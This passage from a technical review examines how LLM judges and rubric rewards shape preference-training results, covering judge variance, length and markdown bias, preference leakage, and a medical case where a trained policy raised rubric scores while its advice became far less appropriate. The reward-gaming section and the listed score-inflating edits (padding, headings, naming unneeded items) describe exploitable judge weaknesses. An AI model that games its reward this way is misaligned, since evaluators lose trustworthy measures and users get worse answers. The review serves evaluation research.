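Pinning the judge's version prevents unannounced updates, but it didn't prevent the changes between Yorke's October runs. Hosted models can give different outputs even at temperature zero. Pinned versions can also be retired, as the GPT-4 Turbo judge was. Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight judge. Yorke cites a 2024 study by Schroeder and Wood-Doughty that found no variation when such judges ran locally at temperature zero.

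Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily accurate, however. Under Yorke's verdict-only instructions, just 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes changed on a rerun, but this was partly because so many were ties. Without human labels, we can't tell whether those verdicts were better.

Averaging several runs of one judge reduces its random variation but not its consistent preferences. If the standard deviation of one total is 0.6 points, the average of four totals has a standard deviation of 0.3. Publishing the raw verdicts, as Yorke did, lets other researchers check the scoring. Publishing the answers too lets them test the answers with another judge.

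A panel of different judges can average out some of their individual preferences. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, combined three small models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On Arena-Hard's prompts, they averaged the three judges' scores and compared the resulting ranking of models with Chatbot Arena's:

| Judge | Kendall's tau |
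|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.730 |
| Panel of the last three | 0.778 |

The panel agreed with the human ranking on about 89% of model pairs, compared with 83% for GPT-4, and cost less than a seventh as much. These judges are long out of date, and the test ranked finished models that differed from one another more than two versions of the same policy would. A panel may still help with current judges, because Yorke's judges disagreed with one another more than GPT-4.1 disagreed with itself. Adding a different judge should therefore add more new information than repeating the same one.

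A panel's average can hide disagreement between judges, though. If GPT-4.1-mini favours a new method by 3.7 points and GPT-5-mini favours SimPO by 1.4, the average is a 1.15-point lead for the new method. Reporting the two results separately is more informative because it shows that which method leads depends on the judge.

### Checks with people

Human comparisons test whether a judge's ranking reflects what people prefer. Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, surveyed 107 people, 50 from a deep learning class and 57 from the technology industry, about answers from four kinds of model. One kind was trained with their own method, COALA, which adds a small trainable network to a frozen language model. The others were trained with DPO, with ORPO, or only on example answers. Neither the participants nor the people running the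 survey knew which model had written which answer.

| Share of human preferences | COALA | DPO | ORPO | Example answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring conversations | 39.1% | 28.8% | 15.5% | 16.6% |
| Film reviews | 42.7% | 24.8% | 20.1% | 12.4% |

Feng and Pilanci also ran AlpacaEval on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o as the judge. On both datasets, for all three models, COALA had the highest length-controlled score, followed by DPO, ORPO and training on examples alone. People ranked the methods in the same order for film reviews. For tutoring, they slightly preferred the model trained only on examples to ORPO, whereas GPT-4o had put ORPO ahead by 7.7 to 13.0 points.

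The size of COALA's lead also differed. For tutoring, GPT-4o scored COALA less than half a point above DPO with two of the three models and 6.1 points above it with the third. People preferred COALA by 10.3 percentage points. The figures aren't on the same scale, because people divided their preferences among four methods and GPT-4o compared each method with a reference answer. Even so, the survey supports COALA's first place more strongly than the automatic scores do.

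COALA learns from one verdict per pair, so its success is not evidence about multi-dimensional signals. A similar survey would be informative for some methods that use those signals but not others. GPRL scores 56.51 on AlpacaEval and the scalar run scores 41.92, which implies, under the Bradley–Terry model, that GPRL should win about 64% of direct comparisons between them. If people preferred GPRL at that rate, about 100 comparisons without ties, each on a different prompt, would probably be enough to confirm its lead. For 2D-DPO's largest AlpacaEval lead over its one-aspect version, the expected win rate is about 50.5%, and confirming it would take more than 70,000 comparisons.

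## Does the judge favour what the training signal taught?

A judge can favour what the training signal taught, but the size of the effect varies widely. For 2D-DPO, whose labels and judge both came from OpenAI, a rough estimate is half a point, close to what its extra aspects appear to add. With rubric rewards, the effect can be much larger. In one medical experiment, training raised the rubric score by 5.5 points, while the appropriateness of the advice fell by 28 points on criteria held out from training.

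### How a taste can favour one signal

A judge that gives one overall verdict still gives some qualities more weight than others. If training improves aspect $i$ by $\Delta_i$ and the judge implicitly gives that aspect the weight $v_i$, the judge's score rises by roughly

$$\sum_i v_i\, \Delta_i$$

Suppose one policy improves only in correctness and another only in completeness and style. Which one wins depends on the judge's weights:

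| | Correctness | Completeness | Style | Gain with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Gain with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | +4 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Policy B | 0 | +3 | +3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The choice of aspects also affects length. The trends in 2D-DPO's sentence scores suggest that a large weight on completeness favours long answers and a large weight on clarity favours short ones. A developer who searches for the aspect weights with the best benchmark score will tend to find weights close to the judge's. Weights chosen for other reasons may also match the judge's by chance.

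Multi-dimensional methods have an extra way to fit a judge, because they have aspect weights to tune and scalar methods do not. But a scalar method can also benefit from a match with the judge. If its overall verdicts come from a model similar to the judge, they already reflect something like the judge's weighting, while a signal that stresses correctness may depart from it. Neither kind of match is a problem if users weight the aspects as the judge does.

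### Length

Recent studies disagree about whether judges still prefer long answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no new facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs, the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so the two negative scores could be due to chance. When the longer answer was more complete, each of the five judges chose it at least 88% of the time.

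Newer judges seem to penalise padding. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) added redundant phrases to the better of two answers and told the judges to ignore length. Five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, chose the better answer 10 to 19 percentage points less often after the change. GPT-4o chose it 4 points less often, and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it 9 points more often. Concise answers might therefore have lowered a method's score with an older judge but raise it with a newer one.

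AlpacaEval's length control can correct for a judge's preference for either long or short answers, because its length coefficient can be positive or negative. A preference for long answers also can't explain why 2D-DPO beat DPO or why GPRL beat the scalar run, since neither method's answers were noticeably longer than its baseline's.

### Formatting

Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of Soumik's five judges. When two answers had the same content but only one used markdown (headings, bold text and lists), the bias score in favour of markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and only +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs preferred markdown 57% of the time, whereas the four judges with the strongest bias preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The human sample is small, but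 the gap is large for most of these judges.

Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict lowered markdown bias to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arena-Hard's style control corrects for markdown formatting, but AlpacaEval's length control doesn't. Two policies with equally long answers can still get different AlpacaEval scores because one uses more lists.

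Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, made the worse of two answers more attractive in one respect and the better one less attractive in the same respect, then counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. When they varied length, the share ranged from 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 73.8% for Auto-J-13B, a model trained specifically for judging. When they varied formatting, it ranged from 12.2% for Kimi K2 to 61.9% for Auto-J-13B.

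These shares overstate the bias of the better judges, because some verdicts change in the opposite direction. Across the 12 biases that Zhou and colleagues tested, 384 of Claude's correct verdicts became wrong and 291 wrong ones became correct, a net loss of 93 out of 4,504. For Auto-J-13B, 1,149 correct verdicts became wrong and 201 wrong ones became correct.

Reward models have similar biases, and their accuracy doesn't reveal them. Two of the reward models in the study each judged 83% of the original pairs correctly, but the edits overturned 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's. A policy trained online against the second model would have more to exploit. Such a difference could help explain why GPRL's reward model produced a much better policy than the Bradley–Terry model did, even though the two kinds of model had similar accuracy in earlier tests. Running these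 bias tests on both reward models could show whether it does.

### Gains with the judge and gains on other tests

A judge's tastes matter less if its scores rise together with results on tests that have known answers. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that this often didn't happen. They started from versions of Llama-3-8B that had learned from three different sets of example answers, and trained each with DPO on UltraFeedback. They then measured the results on Arena-Hard and on SOS-Bench, a combination of 19 existing benchmarks with known answers:

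| Example answers from | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Arena-Hard scores rose in all three cases, while world knowledge scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points, more than the half-point margin of error. Changes in instruction-following scores were within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. Safety improved clearly only for the Magpie model.

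To find out what the judge was rewarding, Feuer and colleagues asked it to grade five criteria separately as well as give an overall verdict. They repeated this with four judges. On average, the overall scores correlated at 0.999 with the grades for style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. The judge gave all these grades together, so its style grade may have just repeated its overall impression.

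Their second experiment is better evidence. They edited the answers of their top-scoring model and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, compressing the answers as far as possible by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone by 96%. Compression may also have removed useful explanations, but a penalty for sarcasm seven times that for a factual error is hard to defend.

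Later results are more mixed. In 2025 experiments by Djuhera and colleagues, DPO raised average scores on tests of knowledge and other abilities, so preference training doesn't have to sacrifice ability for style.

Judges have also become better at detecting bad reasoning. When Lukassen and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the better answer with nonsense, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to react in about 35 of 100 cases beyond chance, compared with 2 to 10 for the 2026 judges. Some of the nonsense was very obvious, however, such as unicorns and dragons in the solution to a simple price problem.

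Judges are still sensitive to tone. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone made the 2026 judges choose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often. The drop was 61 points for GPT-4o and 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so some of the drop may not be bias.

Tests with known answers give some support to multi-dimensional methods. A judge's preferences can't explain λ-DPO's gains in accuracy, though only a small part of those gains came from mixing aspects. Most of the rubrics' lead in the ARES experiments came from IFEval, which a program scores, so a judge's preferences can't explain that part either.

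### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a policy because the policy learned from a model related to the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe the mechanism in *Preference Leakage*. A student model trained on data that another model wrote or labelled picks up some of that model's habits, such as its style and formatting. A judge that shares those habits then scores the student higher than an unrelated judge of equal ability would.

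To measure leakage, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against one another. Let $W_{i,j}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. The leakage score for two models is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{i,i} - A_{i,j}}{A_{i,j}} + \frac{W_{j,j} - A_{j,i}}{A_{j,i}}\right), \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{W_{i,i} + W_{i,j}}{2}$$

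where $A_{i,j}$ is the average win rate of $i$'s student under the two judges. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

The table shows the scores for GPT-4o and Gemini under different conditions:

| Connection between the training data and the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
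| Model from the judge's series wrote them | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Newer series from the judge's family wrote them | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Judge only labelled pairs for DPO | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |

The score measures how much two judges disagree and doesn't show which is right. Surface features explain part of the disagreement. When Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. It fell to 9.8% when they removed the formatting instead. The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, so they evidently don't need to recognise a student to favour it.

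Not all pairs of models showed leakage; the score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero, even though each student was trained on its own teacher's answers. One explanation is that the two models favour similar answers, in which case a judge from another company isn't necessarily independent.

There is little direct evidence that current judges favour their own answers. Soumik found that judges didn't consistently prefer answers from their own model family on 50 pairs of Gemini and Claude answers. Lukassen and colleagues didn't test for self-preference. AlpacaEval's default judge and anchor are both GPT-4 Turbo, so self-preference would lower every tested policy's score, but it might do so less for a policy with GPT-like answers.

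### Which comparisons are exposed

2D-DPO's sentence scores came from GPT-4o and its judge was GPT-4 Turbo. The leakage experiments included this pairing of data source and judge, but with GPT-4o writing the answers, not just labelling them. If leakage through labels shrinks in the same proportion when the judge is a related model instead of the same one, the expected score is

$$5.2\% \times \frac{8.9}{23.6} \approx 2\%$$

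For a policy with a win rate of 30%, that is about 0.6 points. The true effect could be smaller, because GPT-4o's scores never decided which answer counted as chosen in 2D-DPO. Even so, 0.6 points would be more than half of 2D-DPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard with each of its two main starting models.

Leakage biases a comparison only if one method is more exposed than the other:

| Comparison | Source of the labels | Judge | Does the baseline share the exposure? |
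|---|---|---|---|
| 2D-DPO and DPO | GPT-4o for 2D-DPO, probably people for DPO | GPT-4 Turbo | probably not |
| 2D-DPO and 1D-DPO | GPT-4o for both | GPT-4 Turbo | yes, but with a fifth as many scores |
| AMoPO and SimPO | GPT-4o for one of AMoPO's three aspects | GPT-4o | not to the scores in AMoPO's prompts |
| MGDA-Decoupled and CDPO | GPT-4 for both | GPT-4o | yes |
| GPRL and scalar GRPO | the same preference pairs for both | AlpacaEval's judge | yes |

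Models trained on signals from the same source may still learn its preferences to different degrees. Five aspect scores may convey more of GPT-4o's preferences than one score does, so 2D-DPO could have a small advantage even over 1D-DPO. For GPRL, the remaining risk is that its reward model learned the shared preferences better than the Bradley–Terry model did.

### The judge that gives the training reward

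In online training, the judge affects the policy directly. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also called *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same rubrics but five different judges. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating, so every policy learned from a scalar reward.

On HealthBench, the policies scored from 29.6 to 33.9, compared with 25.7 before training. On GPQA Diamond, they scored from 34.5 to 40.6. Training with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge gave the second-best result in medicine but the worst in science. The HealthBench spread of 4.3 points is larger than any of ARL-RR's gains over a fixed weighted average, so a comparison of reward types needs to use the same training judge.

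The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored highest on HealthBench, but GPT-4o-mini also graded the test. Liu, Harrington and colleagues therefore had an unrelated model, GLM-5.3-Flash, grade the same answers. The ranking stayed similar, so using the same model for training and grading doesn't seem to explain the differences in scores.

Training with some judges also made the policy's answers much longer. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the share of answers that reached 4,000 characters rose from 4% to 97%. When the researchers limited answers to about that length, this policy scored 20.8 on a sample of 1,000 prompts, below the untrained model's 26.6. With a much higher limit, on the full set, it scored 32.2, well above the untrained model. But adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini reward shortened the answers considerably and raised the score on the sample from 29.6 to 31.4, so long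 answers weren't necessary for a good score.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues then averaged the ratings of two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, which gave 30.7, between the results for each judge alone. Their own method for combining judges, RaRE, gives more weight to the more confident judge and ignores answers on which the two strongly disagree. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini it reached 36.4, compared with 33.9 for the best single judge. They chose the disagreement threshold using a sample of HealthBench prompts, which may have inflated the gain somewhat. Because the reward was still a scalar, the improvement came from better judging rather than more dimensions.

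### Higher scores and worse answers

A policy can satisfy more of a rubric's criteria while giving worse advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports such a case with Qwen3-4B, trained on medical rubrics with the usual reward, a weighted sum of separately marked criteria. The researchers measured coverage by the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, and appropriateness by the score on physicians' criteria that weren't used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

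Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. When the judges had no rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 94%.

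This happens because a weighted sum lets easy criteria make up for a missed important one. The researchers tested this before training by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about 1 point, roughly as much as deleting the key advice did.

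They then kept the wording of the criteria and changed how the marks became a reward. In one version, the criteria form groups, and a group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $I_k$ is group $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. ProRubric, the method that the paper proposes, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care.

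| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate marks, summed | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with a limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria in their original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped, so length wasn't the main cause. With the same criteria and training method, one overall score for the checklist led to better answers than separate marks did on both measures. The single score also matched ProRubric. In science, however, neither the single score nor the simple grouping helped much, while ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness.

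The loss also depended on the subject. In writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points, and both rubric-free judges almost always preferred the trained policy, but in medicine no rubric reward kept appropriateness at its original level. Language models did all the grading, so the figures show a conflict between two sets of criteria but don't measure harm to patients.

The same experiments give direct evidence that a policy can learn to suit its training judge. The researchers compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's marks with those of a judge from the same family as the training judge. Before training, the related judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria. After training, this happened on nearly half. Both judges recorded a fall in appropriateness, but the related judge recorded a smaller one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is therefore a reason for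 caution about ARL-RR, where one model both trained and graded the policies. The risk applies to both of ARL-RR's rewards, but it could still hide a loss of quality or favour the reward that is easier to exploit.

### Separating better answers from better matching

One test is to vary the annotator and the judge together. A researcher could train a scalar and a multi-dimensional policy on labels from model $a$, train another two on labels from an unrelated model $b$, and have both models judge all the answers. If $L_{a,b}$ is the multi-dimensional policy's lead with labels from $a$ and judge $b$, the part due to matching is about

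$$\frac{L_{a,a} + L_{b,b}}{2} - \frac{L_{a,b} + L_{b,a}}{2}$$

If the lead averages 3 points when the annotator is also the judge and 1 point when it isn't, about 2 points come from using the same model for both. The test can't detect preferences that the two models share, such as the preference for markdown that Soumik found in models from three companies.

Removing the style from the answers can reveal some of the preferences that a judge shares with the training signal. A third model would rewrite both policies' answers in the same plain format, and the judges would compare them again. If one policy still leads, its lead is unlikely to come from formatting. But the rewriting could also erase a real improvement in clarity, so the test puts methods that train for clarity at a disadvantage.

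Tests with known answers don't depend on a judge's preferences, but they cover only part of what users want. For open-ended questions, people can compare answers without knowing which training method produced them, or experts can write criteria that aren't used in training. The criteria should include ways an answer can fail, because criteria that only list things to mention reward the same padding in the test as in training.

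The easiest check requires no training. A researcher can pad an answer, add headings, name an irrelevant item or delete the main recommendation, then measure how each edit changes the training reward and the benchmark judge's score. If the same useless edits raise both, a policy can learn to make them and its benchmark score will rise.
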